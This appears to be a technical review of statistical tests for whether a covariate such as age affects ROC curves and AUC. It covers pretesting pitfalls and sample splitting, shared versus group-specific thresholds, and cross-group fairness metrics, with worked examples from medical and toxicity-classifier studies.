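A simpler option is to fit a ROC-GLM, in which age has a straight-line effect, and test whether the age coefficient α₂ is zero. The analyst divides the estimate of α₂ by its bootstrap standard error and compares the result with a standard normal distribution. In the newborn hearing data, the published interval for α₂ implies z = 1.6 and p = 0.11.

If the model also contains the product term α₃xΦ⁻¹(p), the analyst should test α₂ and α₃ together, because the null hypothesis of constant discrimination requires both to be zero. Testing α₂ alone checks only the effect of age at a false positive rate of 50%, where Φ⁻¹(p) is zero, and that rate is higher than most users would accept.

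When discrimination rises or falls steadily with age, the straight-line test usually has more power than the additive test because it estimates one number instead of a whole function. But it can miss a curved effect. In the simulated setting where the AUC was 0.50 in the middle of the covariate's range and 0.92 at both ends, the best-fitting straight line is flat, so a straight-line test would have essentially no power at any sample size. The additive test detected the effect in almost every dataset with 200 people per class.

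AUC regression models the conditional AUC itself, for example as

AUC(x) = Φ(γ₀ + γ₁x),

and tests whether γ₁ is zero. It does not require a model for the shape of the ROC curve. However, Yao and colleagues point out that regression on the AUC loses the connection with thresholds, so it cannot predict the error rates that a given threshold would produce at a given age. It also cannot detect a curve that changes shape with age while its AUC stays the same.

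### Choosing between the tests

| Test | Age effects the model allows | Covariates | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROC-GLM coefficient | Straight-line | Several | Rises and falls that cancel out |
| AUC regression coefficient | Usually straight-line | Several | Changes in shape that leave the AUC unchanged |
| 2011 test (INPROCreg) | Smooth changes in the mean and spread of scores | One, continuous | Other changes in the score distribution, such as growing skewness |
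| Additive test (DNPROCreg) | Smooth rises and falls of the whole curve | Several, including groups such as sex | Changes in shape with little overall rise or fall |

The 2011 test allows the ROC curve to change shape with age because the spread of scores can change differently in cases and controls. The additive model does not allow this change in shape. To do so, it would need a term that depends on both age and the false positive rate, and Rodríguez-Álvarez and colleagues knew of no method that would guarantee a valid, non-decreasing ROC curve with such a term.

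They recommend using both induced and direct regression where possible. Induced regression can show why discrimination changes, for instance because the class means converge or the scores become more spread out. Direct regression makes it easier to include several covariates and to test one while adjusting for the others.

They applied both to a computer system that searches mammograms for tumours. The score was the output of a filter that enhances round, bright shapes. The data contained 384 real masses and 2,412 false detections, and the covariate was the average brightness of the suspicious region. In fatty breast tissue, the filter worked less well in brighter regions (p < 0.001 in the additive test). In dense tissue, the p-value was 0.54, and the paper concludes that accuracy is constant. The estimated AUC was nearly flat, but a large p-value alone cannot establish that accuracy is constant.

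The test of whether brightness had a different effect in the two kinds of tissue gave p = 0.02 when the statistic used absolute values and p = 0.10 when it used squares. The researchers concluded, partly from the other results, that the effects differed. An analyst should choose one statistic in advance to avoid favoring whichever gives the smaller p-value. The 2,796 regions came from 580 mammograms, almost five per image, but the bootstrap treated them as independent. If regions in the same image tend to have similar scores, the p-values are probably too small.

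### Comparing two markers at one age

Some tests with similar names answer a different question. Fanjul-Hevia, Pardo-Fernández and colleagues (2022), in *A test for comparing conditional ROC curves with multidimensional covariates*, compare two or more markers at one fixed covariate value. For K markers, the null hypothesis at x is

H₀: ROC₁ˣ(p) = … = ROC_Kˣ(p) for every p.

One example concerns patients with fluid around the lungs, which may be due to a malignant tumour. It compares two tumour markers in patients of a given age with a given level of the enzyme neuron-specific enolase. Doctors could use this comparison to choose the better marker for a particular patient.

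This test cannot establish whether either marker works equally well at all ages. Suppose both markers have the same ROC curve at 45, with an AUC of 0.85, and the same curve at 75, with an AUC of 0.65. The null hypothesis is true at both ages, although both markers discriminate much less well at 75. The null hypothesis can also be false when neither marker changes with age, if one is better than the other at every age.

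The bootstrap also differs. Simulating data in which several markers have equal conditional curves is not straightforward, so Fanjul-Hevia and colleagues resample from the fitted models without forcing the curves to be equal. They measure how much each bootstrap curve differs from its original estimate, which shows how much the curves vary by chance, and compare the observed differences between markers with this variation.

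### Why a score-by-age interaction is not a test of discrimination

Many analysts would use a more familiar method. They would fit a logistic regression that predicts class from the score, age and their product, and treat a significant product term as evidence that discrimination varies with age:

log odds of being a case = β₀ + β₁ × score + β₂ × age + β₃ × score × age

At a given age, the slope of the score is β₁ + β₃ × age, which is the increase in the log odds for a one-unit increase in the score. The AUC does not depend on the score's units.

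The difference is easy to see when scores at each age are normal with the same standard deviation s in both classes. Write m₀ and m₁ for the means of controls and cases. The log odds at score y equal a constant plus the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities:

[(y − m₀)² − (y − m₁)²] / (2s²) = y(m₁ − m₀)/s² + a term without y

The logistic slope is therefore the gap between the classes divided by the variance, (m₁ − m₀)/s², while the AUC, Φ((m₁ − m₀)/(s√2)), depends on the gap divided by the standard deviation.

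| Gap between class means | Standard deviation | Logistic slope | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.76 |

If the first row describes young people and the second describes old people, the slopes are the same, so there is no interaction, even though the model discriminates far better among the old. If the third row describes old people instead, their slope is half that of the young, so a large study would find a highly significant interaction even though discrimination is the same in both groups.

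The first two rows can describe a perfectly calibrated model. Suppose half of the people in each age group are cases, and the class means are −0.5 and 0.5 among the young and −2 and 2 among the old. The score then equals the true log odds in both groups. Any score that equals the true log odds has a logistic slope of 1 at every age, however much its AUC varies. The interaction is therefore closer to a check of calibration than a test of discrimination.

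In this normal model, the two tests agree only if the standard deviation is the same at every age. Dividing each score by the standard deviation at that person's age would make the logistic slope equal to the standardised gap. But this adjustment relies on normal scores with equal spreads in the two classes, and the ROC tests above do not.

### Language models and coronary intervention

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) relied on such an interaction in *Evaluation of large language models in percutaneous coronary intervention decision-making*. They studied 93 patients with narrowed coronary arteries at a Shanghai hospital. Fifteen versions of large language models each gave a yes-or-no answer on whether a patient needed percutaneous coronary intervention, a procedure that opens a narrowed artery. The researchers combined these votes into a score and compared it with what the doctors had done.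 About 68% of the patients had received the procedure.

They fitted a logistic regression in which the effect of the score could vary smoothly with age. The interaction between score and age had p = 0.00089, and they concluded that age changes the model's discriminative performance.

The p-value does not support that conclusion, because the slope can change while discrimination stays the same. For example, the models' votes might split more evenly for older patients, so their scores bunch in the middle. If the gap between the class means and the standard deviation within each class were both half as large as in younger patients, the logistic slope would double, but the AUC would stay the same. The interaction may therefore mean only that the same share of votes corresponds to a different chance of intervention at different ages.

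The p-value may also be too small. The regression apparently has about nine coefficients besides the intercept, but only about 30 patients did not have the procedure. The p-value comes from a likelihood-ratio test, which can be unreliable with so few people per coefficient, especially when the score separates the classes almost perfectly, and the main ensemble had an AUC of 0.957.

Lin and colleagues also compared the AUCs of younger and older patients, which does address discrimination. They tried every age cut-off that left at least ten patients in each group and corrected for the number of comparisons. Differences remained significant at 73, 75 and 76. Most patients stay in the same group at all three cut-offs, so these are not three separate findings.

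The older groups were also very small. The patients' mean age was 66.6 (SD 9.3), so if their ages were roughly normally distributed, about 23 patients were over 73 and about 15 were over 76. If a third of those 15 had no intervention, the AUC in the oldest group was computed from about ten cases and five controls. By the Hanley–McNeil formula, an AUC of 0.80 from so few patients would have a 95% interval of about ±0.23. With so few controls, one or two unusual patients could create or remove a large difference in AUC, and a bootstrap that resamples the same few patients may understate this uncertainty.

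A test of constant discrimination would be appropriate, but 93 patients are probably too few for it. In the simulations above, 50 cases and 50 controls gave only a 16% chance of detecting a change in AUC from 0.51 to 0.85, and the coronary study had fewer controls than that. For these patients, it would be more informative to report the difference in AUC between those below and above one age cut-off chosen in advance, with its confidence interval, and to leave testing for a trend with age to a larger study.

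## Testing whether the covariate can be ignored

A score can separate cases from controls equally well at every age and still have a misleading pooled ROC curve. An analyst who finds no sign that discrimination varies with age therefore still has to choose between the pooled curve and the AROC. In 2024, Fanjul-Hevia and colleagues proposed a test to guide this choice. The null hypothesis is

H₀: AROC(p) = ROC(p) for every false positive rate p.

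*A new test for assessing the covariate effect in ROC curves* presents a test of whether using one threshold for everyone gives the same ROC curve as using a separate threshold for each age. Both curves combine people of all ages, so they can be identical even if the score is useless at some ages. The test therefore doesn't establish whether the score works better at some ages than at others, although the title may suggest that it does.

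### How the test works

Write D(p) for the estimated AROC minus the estimated pooled curve at false positive rate p. The test offers three measures of the distance between the curves:

- L1, the area between the curves: ∫ |D(p)| dp
- L2, the integral of the squared gap: ∫ D(p)² dp
- KS (for Kolmogorov–Smirnov), the largest vertical gap: max |D(p)|

Any factor for sample size cancels out of the p-value. The measures differ in how they treat a large gap between the curves over a narrow range of false positive rates. If the curves are 0.05 apart everywhere, L1 is 0.05, L2 is 0.0025 and KS is 0.05. If they are 0.5 apart over a tenth of the false positive rate range and equal elsewhere, L1 is still 0.05, but L2 and KS are ten times as large.

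If the analyst estimated both curves from the same people, their errors would be correlated, because an unusually high-scoring group of cases would raise both. Fanjul-Hevia and colleagues avoid this by splitting the sample at random and estimating each curve from a different part. The procedure is then:

1. Estimate the pooled curve from one part of the data and the AROC from the other.
2. Calculate the distance between the two curves.
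3. Draw a bootstrap sample for each part and estimate both curves again.
4. At each false positive rate, subtract the original gap D(p) from the new gap, and calculate the distance measure from what remains.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times. The p-value is the share of bootstrap distances at least as large as the original one.

The tests of constant discrimination in the previous section simulate data in which the null hypothesis is true. That would be awkward here because the pooled curve and the AROC can coincide for several different reasons. Step 4 instead subtracts the gap in the original data from each bootstrap gap. Because the bootstrap gaps scatter around the original gap, this leaves only sampling error.

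Suppose the analyst compares only the areas under the two curves and observes a gap of 0.04 with a standard error of 0.01, which is strong evidence of a difference. The bootstrap gaps centre on 0.04, so about half of them are at least as large as the observed gap, and using them directly would give a p-value of about 0.5. Subtracting 0.04 from each bootstrap gap first gives a p-value below 0.001.

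Derumigny, Galanis and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping not under the null?*, prove that this kind of centring works for a broad class of tests. In large samples, a correctly centred bootstrap has the same power against small departures from the null hypothesis as one that simulates data under the null. Their worked examples include tests of independence and of regression coefficients, but not ROC curves, so the paper supports the logic of step 4 but doesn't show how accurate this test is.

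The R function Test.ROCAROC carries out the test using kernel smoothing, with a bandwidth chosen by cross-validation. The user sets the number of bootstrap samples and the share of the data used for the pooled curve. The function returns a p-value for each of the three distances, so the analyst should choose a distance in advance. It also returns the two estimated curves, but these are estimated from different people, so part of any visible gap between them is due to chance.

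### Four scenarios

Fanjul-Hevia and colleagues use four scenarios to show how this test differs from a test of constant discrimination.

| Scenario | Discrimination across the covariate | Pooled curve and AROC |
|---|---|---|
| A | Constant | Coincide |
| B | Varies | Coincide |
| C | Constant | Differ |
| D | Varies | Differ |

In scenario B, the conditional AUC ranges from 0.50 to 0.98 across covariate values. The two curves still coincide because the controls' scores do not depend on the covariate.

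Suppose there are two age groups. Controls have a mean score of 0 in both, while cases have a mean of 0 among the young and 2.9 among the old. All standard deviations are 1. The AUC is then 0.50 for the young and 0.98 for the old. If each group contains half of the cases, the adjusted AUC is 0.74. The pooled AUC is also 0.74, because young and old controls have the same score distribution.

The null hypothesis of the pooled-curve test is true here, so a test at the 5% level should give a non-significant result about 95% of the time, even with a larger sample. A non-significant result is therefore not evidence that a model works equally well in different subgroups.

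In Scenario C, conversely, the score discriminates equally well at every covariate value, but the pooled curve differs from the AROC because the covariate shifts the scores. A significant result is correct here, but an auditor would be wrong to take it as evidence of unequal discrimination.

The researchers simulated 1,000 datasets for each setting. With the L2 distance and an even split, the test detected the difference in scenario C in 84% of datasets when there were 500 cases and 500 controls, but in only 28% when there were 100 of each, so it usually misses a difference of this size in a small study.

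Other differences may be much harder or easier to detect, because the gap between the curves depends on how the covariate is distributed in the two classes. Inácio de Carvalho and Rodríguez-Álvarez give an example in which the mean score is 0.5 plus the covariate for controls and 0.75 plus the covariate for cases, with a standard deviation of 0.3 around each mean. The covariate itself has a standard deviation of 0.15 in both classes. The binormal formula gives an AUC of 0.72 at every covariate value, so the adjusted AUC is always 0.72. The pooled AUC varies widely:

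| Mean of the covariate in cases, compared with controls | Pooled AUC | Adjusted AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 lower | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| Equal | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 0.4 higher | 0.91 | 0.72 |

With 500 cases, 500 controls and an even split, a simple comparison of the two AUCs would detect the gap in the middle row only about one time in ten, but would almost always detect the gaps in the other two rows.

### The two-step procedure

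Fanjul-Hevia and colleagues combine the two tests into a rule for choosing a curve. It follows the usual advice on when to report the conditional curves and when to report the AROC, which Inácio and colleagues also give, and adds the pooled curve as a third option:

1. Test whether discrimination is constant. If the result is significant, report the conditional curves.
2. Otherwise, test whether the pooled curve equals the AROC. If that result is significant, report the AROC. If not, report the pooled curve.

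The order matters because an analyst who began with the pooled-curve test would usually stop there in scenario B and report a single curve.

The researchers applied the procedure to blood markers for prediabetes, in which blood sugar is above normal but not high enough to diagnose diabetes. The data contain 405 cases and 1,091 controls, and the covariate is age. One marker is glycated albumin, a blood protein with sugar attached, which reflects average blood sugar over the previous few weeks. Another is GP22, whose sign the researchers reversed so that higher values point to prediabetes.

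| Marker | p-value, constant discrimination | p-value, pooled curve equals AROC | Curve to report at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glycated albumin | 0.073 | 0.782 | Pooled |
| A further blood marker | 0.853 | 0.910 | Pooled |
| GP22, sign reversed | 0.523 | below 0.001 | AROC |

GP22 resembles scenario C. The data show no clear change in discrimination with age, but they do show a difference between the pooled and age-adjusted curves. Part of the marker's pooled performance therefore reflects the ages of cases and controls rather than its ability to separate people of the same age.

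The result for glycated albumin is less clear. At the 5% level the procedure leads to the pooled curve, which ignores age, but at the 10% level the test of constant discrimination is significant and the procedure leads to a separate curve for each age. These are the two most different outcomes the procedure can have, and the choice between them depends on a convention about significance levels.

The p-value of 0.782 does not help determine whether glycated albumin discriminates better at some ages. Even if it does, its pooled curve could equal its AROC, as in scenario B.

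### Large p-values are not proof

The procedure recommends the pooled curve only when both results are non-significant. But as Halsey (2025) stresses in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, a p-value can be evidence against a null hypothesis but never for it. Fanjul-Hevia and colleagues partly anticipate this objection, since they accept the pooled curve only once it is established that the covariate does not affect discrimination. That is the right condition, but a non-significant test doesn't show that it holds.

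The p-values of 0.782 and 0.910 do not rule out a difference in the prediabetes data that many readers would consider important. With an even split, each curve would come from about 200 cases and 550 controls. For two AUCs between 0.65 and 0.75, the Hanley–McNeil formula then gives a standard error of about 0.03 for their difference. A comparison of the AUCs would have 80% power only if the true difference were at least about 0.09.

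An equivalence test with a margin chosen in advance would address the problem directly. The analyst could apply one to the gap between the pooled and adjusted AUCs, and another to the differences between conditional AUCs.

Running two tests in sequence adds to the uncertainty. In scenario C, the AROC is the right choice. If the test of constant discrimination has a 5% false-alarm rate and the two results are independent, the procedure would lead to the AROC in about 27% of studies and the pooled curve in 68% with 100 people in each class. With 500 in each class, the figures would be about 80% for the AROC and 15% for the pooled curve.

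The consequences are worse when discrimination varies. In the previous section's simulations, the additive test with 200 cases and 200 controls failed to detect a fall in AUC to near chance in 44% of datasets. If the controls' scores did not depend on age, the pooled-curve test would fail to reject in about 95% of those datasets. Around 42% of such studies would therefore end with a recommendation to ignore age, even though the score barely separates cases from controls at some ages.

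Medical statisticians have met this kind of problem in crossover trials, where each patient receives two treatments in an order that varies between patients. For many years, the standard analysis began with a preliminary test, whose result determined how to compare the treatments. *The impact of a Hausman pretest, applied to panel data* (2014) cites Freeman's conclusion that this procedure "is too potentially misleading to be of practical use".

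The final analysis, however, proceeds as if the analyst had chosen the method in advance. According to the same work, the effect of such preliminary choices on confidence intervals ranges from benign to very harmful. An ordinary interval around the pooled AUC would likewise not account for the chance that different data would have led the analyst to choose the AROC.

*Comparing binary classification methods using covariate information* (Fanjul-Hevia, Pardo-Fernández and González-Manteiga, 2025) extends the approach by first determining which type of curve suits each situation and then proposing tests that compare classifiers using those curves. A comparison has to use the same type of curve for every classifier. In the prediabetes data, the adjusted AUC of GP22 compares people of the same age, whereas the pooled AUC of glycated albumin also compares people of different ages, so a difference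 between the two AUCs would not show which marker is better.

### What splitting the sample costs

Splitting makes the errors in the two curves independent but greatly reduces power. If the area under each curve, estimated from the full sample, has variance v, and the two estimates have correlation r, the gap between them has variance 2v(1 − r). If each area is estimated from only half of the sample, its variance doubles to 2v, and the gap has variance 4v.

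The split analysis therefore needs 2/(1 − r) times as many people for the same precision, which is 4 times as many if r is 0.5 and 10 times if r is 0.8. The correlation r is probably high when the covariate has only a modest effect, because both curves are then based on nearly the same ranking of nearly the same scores.

Estimating both curves from everyone and resampling each person's data as a unit would preserve this correlation and use all the data. But when the covariate has no effect, the two estimates may be almost identical, and the usual large-sample approximations can then fail. Splitting the sample avoids this problem. A version without the split would need its own simulations to check the false-alarm rate.

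The result also depends on which subjects are assigned to which part. Guo and Shah (2023), in *Rank-transformed subsampling*, note that two analyses of the same data can disagree for this reason alone. In their simplest model, the test statistics from different splits are normal and correlated. If the test has 50% power and the correlation is 0.5, two analysts who split the same data differently would reach opposite conclusions a third of the time. Averaging the statistic over many splits, with an adjusted cut-off, would almost remove the disagreement and raise the power to about 75%.

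Guo and Shah's method estimates that cut-off by repeating the whole analysis on smaller subsamples, which takes a lot of computing when each analysis already includes a bootstrap. A simpler option is to average the p-values from many splits and double the result. Suppose five splits give p-values of 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.11 and 0.20. The average is 0.08, so the combined p-value is 0.16, and reporting only the 0.02 would be misleading. Doubling protects against false alarms however the p-values are related, but it can reduce power below that of a single split.

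### Letting the use decide

An analyst can often learn more by looking at the controls' scores. If these have the same distribution at every age, the pooled curve and the AROC must coincide, and the analyst can check this without splitting the sample. Janes and colleagues recommend adjusting for covariates that affect the controls' scores.

The size of a covariate's effect matters as well as its statistical significance. In data on newborn hearing tests, a regression on 4,907 control ears found a highly significant effect of age on one test's scores (p < 0.001), but age and sex together explained only 0.8% of the variation. If these covariates had the same distribution among cases and controls, ignoring them would change the test's AUC of 0.629 by only about 0.001. The change could be larger if cases and controls differed much in age.

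The choice of curve should also depend on how people will use the score. Whatever the p-value, a clinic needs the pooled curve if it applies one threshold to everyone and the AROC if it sets thresholds by age.

Switching to the pooled curve after a non-significant test gains little when the purpose is to evaluate the score among people of the same age. If the pooled and covariate-adjusted curves coincide, the AROC already estimates the right curve, though it requires a model for the controls. If they differ, the switch introduces an error. Inácio de Carvalho and Rodríguez-Álvarez advise reporting the conditional curves where possible, with the AROC as a summary, whenever covariates affect the scores.

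The covariate may still matter even if both null hypotheses are true. In the example above with an AUC of 0.72 at every covariate value, suppose the covariate's mean is about 0.03 higher in cases than in controls. The spread that the covariate adds to the scores lowers the pooled curve, while the difference in means raises it. These effects cancel, so the pooled curve equals the AROC at every false positive rate.

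A large enough study would correctly find no difference with either test, and the two-step procedure would lead an analyst to use the pooled curve. But a common threshold with an overall false positive rate of 10% would flag about 3% of controls whose covariate value is one standard deviation below average and about 18% of those one standard deviation above. Fanjul-Hevia and colleagues warn that a covariate that leaves discrimination unchanged can still change the best threshold.

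## Checking what equal ROC curves leave open

Two groups with identical ROC curves can have very different error rates. The curve shows which pairs of true and false positive rates are possible, but the threshold determines which pair each group gets.

In the earlier example with two age groups, scores average 2 points higher in the older group than in the younger one, and the AUC is 0.856 in both. The table compares a clinic that flags everyone who scores at least 2 with one that uses a separate threshold for each age group.

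| Thresholds | False positive rate, young | False positive rate, old | True positive rate, young | True positive rate, old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 for everyone | 2% | 50% | 31% | 93% |
| 0.84 for the young, 2.84 for the old | 20% | 20% | 74% | 74% |

With a single threshold, the clinic misses 69% of young cases and falsely flags half of old controls. A test of constant discrimination cannot detect this problem at any sample size, because discrimination does not vary with age.

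The problem is not visible in the AROC either, because the AROC describes a system with a separate threshold for each covariate value. If half of the cases and half of the controls are old, a single threshold of 2 gives an overall false positive rate of 26% and a true positive rate of 62%, whereas the AROC gives a true positive rate of 81% at the same false positive rate. If 80% of cases and 20% of controls are old, the same threshold gives an overall false positive rate of 12% and a true positive rate of 81%, but the AROC gives only 62% at that false positive rate.

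The pooled curve correctly gives the overall error rates at the single threshold, but to see how errors differ between groups, an analyst has to calculate both error rates for each group at the threshold the model will use.

### Shared thresholds in practice

*Dynamic Prediction of Emergency Department Admissions Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence* tested a model that predicts whether emergency patients will be admitted to hospital. In 77,481 visits, the AUC was 0.809 for patients aged 65 or over and 0.815 for younger patients. But with one threshold for both groups, the true positive rate was 87% in the older group and 75% in the younger group, and the false positive rates were 44% and 32%. Using separate thresholds narrowed the gaps from about 12 points each to 2 and 3 points.

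Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern for race in a larger study, *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, which tested 117 models that detect 13 findings on chest X-rays. They set each model's threshold to catch 80% of cases in validation data, then compared the best and worst race groups within each of two American hospitals. No difference in AUC was significant in either hospital. The difference in false positive rates was significant for 107 models in one hospital, with a median of 12 percentage points, and for 54 models in the other, with a median of 6.

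A lower false positive rate did not mean that a model worked better for a group. Among patients under 40 in the first hospital, the median false positive rate was 13% for Hispanic or Latino patients and 28% for white patients, but the median true positive rate was also lower for Hispanic or Latino patients, at 50% compared with 70%. In a binormal model with equal spreads, both pairs of rates give an AUC of about 0.78 or 0.79. The models may therefore separate cases from controls about equally well in the two groups, but the shared threshold is in effect stricter for Hispanic or Latino patients.

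The study does not show that the AUCs were equal. In the first hospital, the median gap between the best and worst race groups was 0.060, and a gap typically had to exceed about 0.082 to be significant even before correction for multiple tests. The researchers added noise to one group's scores to check how well their test detects real differences. When the noise produced a median AUC gap of 0.042, the test detected it only 25% of the time. Lotfinia and colleagues call for equivalence tests in larger datasets.

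Within hospitals, the false positive rate differed between age bands for 116 of the 117 models. The AUC also differed significantly for 64, so thresholds were not the only source of the age differences.

### Does the same score mean the same risk?

Error rates at a shared threshold can differ between groups because one group is truly at higher risk, or because the same score corresponds to different risks in different groups. Checking calibration within groups, or whether predicted risks match observed frequencies in each group, distinguishes these explanations. If the score is not a probability, the analyst can check whether people with the same score have the same risk in every group.

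In the two-age-group example, the log odds of being a case at score y are

young: log(π/(1 − π)) + 1.5(y − 0.75)

old: log(π/(1 − π)) + 1.5(y − 2.75)

where π is the group's base rate, the share of its members who are cases. The two expressions are equal if the first term is 3 higher for the old, for example if 18% of the young and 82% of the old are cases. A given score then means the same risk at both ages. If half of each group are cases, the same score means a much higher risk for a young person.

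Each cell in the table gives the figure for the young population first, then the old. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are cases.

| Base rates | Thresholds | Risk of a person exactly at the threshold | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18%, 82% | 2, 2 | 59%, 59% | 75%, 89% |
| 18%, 82% | 0.84, 2.84 | 20%, 84% | 45%, 94% |
| 50%, 50% | 2, 2 | 87%, 25% | 93%, 65% |
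| 50%, 50% | 0.84, 2.84 | 53%, 53% | 79%, 79% |

The two populations have the same ROC curves, and the same error rates at any given thresholds, but separate thresholds for young and old people help in only one of them. When the base rates are equal, a shared threshold flags young people only if their risk is at least 87%, but flags old people at 25%. *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Rate Parity* (2022) describes this effect, in which miscalibration turns one score threshold into different effective thresholds. Separate thresholds correct it. When the base rates are 18% and 82%, the shared threshold already flags everyone at the same level of risk, and separate thresholds would make that level differ by age group.

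Predictive values show whether a positive result means the same thing in each group, which matters to the people who receive it. They can differ even when the score is calibrated. In the first row, everyone at the threshold has a 59% risk, but flagged old people tend to score further above the threshold than flagged young people. In the emergency data, the published rates imply that about 72% of flagged older patients were admitted, compared with 52% of flagged younger ones.

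Calibration can be checked without choosing a threshold, so it is useful when doctors or judges see the score and make their own decisions. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) recommends attention to calibration for this reason, but warns that statistical biases are especially problematic when researchers compare groups of different sizes. For example, the average absolute gap between predicted and observed risk is larger by chance in a small group, as is ABROCA.

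*Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* compared predicted with observed deaths among intensive-care patients. The calibration gap was 2.4 percentage points among 895 Black patients and 3.0 points, in the opposite direction, among 1,826 patients of other or unknown race. The researchers flagged both groups for recalibration. If about 10% of patients in each group died, the gaps' standard errors would be about 1.0 and 0.7 points, so the second gap would be much harder to attribute to chance.

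A well-calibrated score can still discriminate poorly. A model that gives everyone in a group the group's average risk is perfectly calibrated within each group but has an AUC of 0.5 in each. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, describe how a bank could exploit this by assessing applicants only by neighbourhood, ignoring their incomes and credit histories, and using the calibrated scores to refuse creditworthy people from minority areas.

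### Arguments for and against separate thresholds

If two groups have the same ROC curve, separate thresholds can give them the same error rates without retraining the model, but changing thresholds cannot fix poor discrimination. In *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025), a new threshold for one age group raised sensitivity by 4.71% and lowered specificity by only 0.41%, but sensitivity remained well below the overall average. Lowering the threshold further would have produced more false alarms.

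Users can apply separate thresholds only if they know each person's group when making the decision. Hospitals almost always record age, but many do not record race. Each group also needs enough data. If an analyst chooses a threshold that gives a 20% false positive rate among 50 controls, the actual rate could easily be anywhere from about 9% to 31%. With 500 controls, the range would be about 16% to 24%.

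Whether separate thresholds are fair is more contested. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that it is often better to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply one risk threshold to everyone. In their argument, the best threshold depends on the benefits and harms of the decision. For example, if preventing a crime does twice as much good as detaining a defendant before trial does harm, detention is worthwhile when the risk is at least 50%. If those benefits and harms are the same for everyone, the best risk threshold is too.

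Groups with different distributions of risk will then have different error rates even if every risk estimate is correct, a problem known as infra-marginality. In the population with base rates of 18% and 82%, equalising the error rates would mean flagging young people with a 20% risk while leaving old people with an 80% risk unflagged. This could harm both groups, because more healthy young people would have unnecessary tests and more sick old people would miss tests they need.

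The case for equal error rates concerns the people who are misclassified. With a threshold of 2, a healthy old person has a 50% chance of a false alarm, compared with 2% for a healthy young person. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) explain the objection to such a difference, which is that controls in the higher-scoring group have done nothing to warrant their higher scores. This objection carries more weight when a positive result leads to punishment than when it leads to a harmless extra test.

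The argument for a single risk threshold also depends on accurate risk estimates and equal costs across groups. If the police arrest members of one group more often for the same offence, a model trained on arrests may overstate that group's risk of offending. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that detaining Black defendants might, hypothetically, be more socially costly than detaining white defendants, which could justify separate thresholds. Wider effects, such as the effect of lending standards on the long-run distribution of wealth, could also justify them.

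The law may limit the choice of thresholds. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe American law as it stood in 2018, when courts applied heightened scrutiny to government decisions based explicitly on race or gender. Employment and housing statutes could also prohibit practices with unjustified adverse effects on a protected group, even without discriminatory intent. Separate thresholds could therefore cause legal problems because they treat groups differently, but a shared threshold could also cause them through its effects. The rules vary by country, sector and characteristic, so the law may treat an age-adjusted cut-off for a blood test such as D-dimer very differently from a race-specific cut-off for a loan.

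The difference between using separate thresholds and improving the score is partly a matter of form. In data from Broward County, Florida, women who scored 7 on COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, reoffended about as often as men who scored 5. Recalibrating the score by sex and then applying one risk threshold would have much the same effect as using a cut-off of 5 for men and 7 for women. In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court accepted a gender-specific risk tool because it improved accuracy, but did not rule on whether the tool violated constitutional equal protection.

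### Ranking people from different groups

Sometimes there is no fixed threshold, as when a clinic ranks everyone by risk and offers its limited appointments to those at the top. People from different groups then compete for the same appointments, but each group's AUC compares only people within that group.

Cross-group AUCs measure how cases in one group rank against controls in another, which each group's own ROC curve leaves out. *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (Kallus and Zhou, 2019) defines xAUC(a, b) as the chance that a random case from group a scores above a random control from group b. In the two-age-group example, the xAUCs are the figures given earlier for mixed-age pairs, 0.99 for old cases against young controls and 0.36 for young cases against old controls. Ordinary AUC software can calculate an xAUC from the cases of one group and the controls of the other,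 and DeLong's method gives its confidence interval.

Kallus and Zhou found a smaller gap in a model of ten-year heart disease risk trained on Framingham study data. The AUC was 0.768 in both men and women. The model ranked men who developed heart disease above women who did not 79.5% of the time, but it ranked women who developed it above men who did not only 73.7% of the time. If doctors used this score to allocate preventive care, they would more often pass over women who needed it in favor of men who did not than the reverse.

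A calibrated score can still have a low cross-group AUC. Kallus and Zhou trained a model on the COMPAS data in which higher scores meant a lower risk of violent reoffending. The score was well calibrated in both groups, yet Black defendants who did not reoffend outranked white reoffenders in only 60% of pairs, while white defendants who did not reoffend outranked Black reoffenders in 81%. Kallus and Zhou caution that when base rates differ, treating such a gap as unfair involves a value judgement that people from each group should face similar risks of being misranked.

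Developers of toxicity classifiers, which detect abusive comments, use two closely related measures. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, compare comments that mention a given identity (the subgroup) with the remaining comments (the background):

- The background-positive, subgroup-negative AUC (BPSN) is the chance that a toxic background comment scores above a harmless comment that mentions the identity. A low value warns of false positives in the subgroup.
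- The background-negative, subgroup-positive AUC (BNSP) is the chance that a toxic comment that mentions the identity scores above a harmless background comment. A low value warns of missed cases in the subgroup.

With only two groups, these are the two xAUCs. In the age example, with the old as the subgroup, the BPSN AUC is 0.36 and the BNSP AUC is 0.99.

Borkan and colleagues applied these measures to an early version of Perspective, a public toxicity classifier, on simple sentences generated from templates. For sentences containing the word "homosexual", the AUC within the subgroup was 0.98, so the model distinguished toxic from harmless sentences almost perfectly. But the BPSN AUC was only 0.43, because harmless sentences with the word often scored higher than toxic sentences without it. The BPSN AUC rose to 0.91 in a later version trained with additional harmless examples. Researchers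 still use these measures. *Bi-Attention HateXplain* (2026), for example, evaluates a hate-speech classifier with all three AUCs, taking a generalised mean of each across groups.

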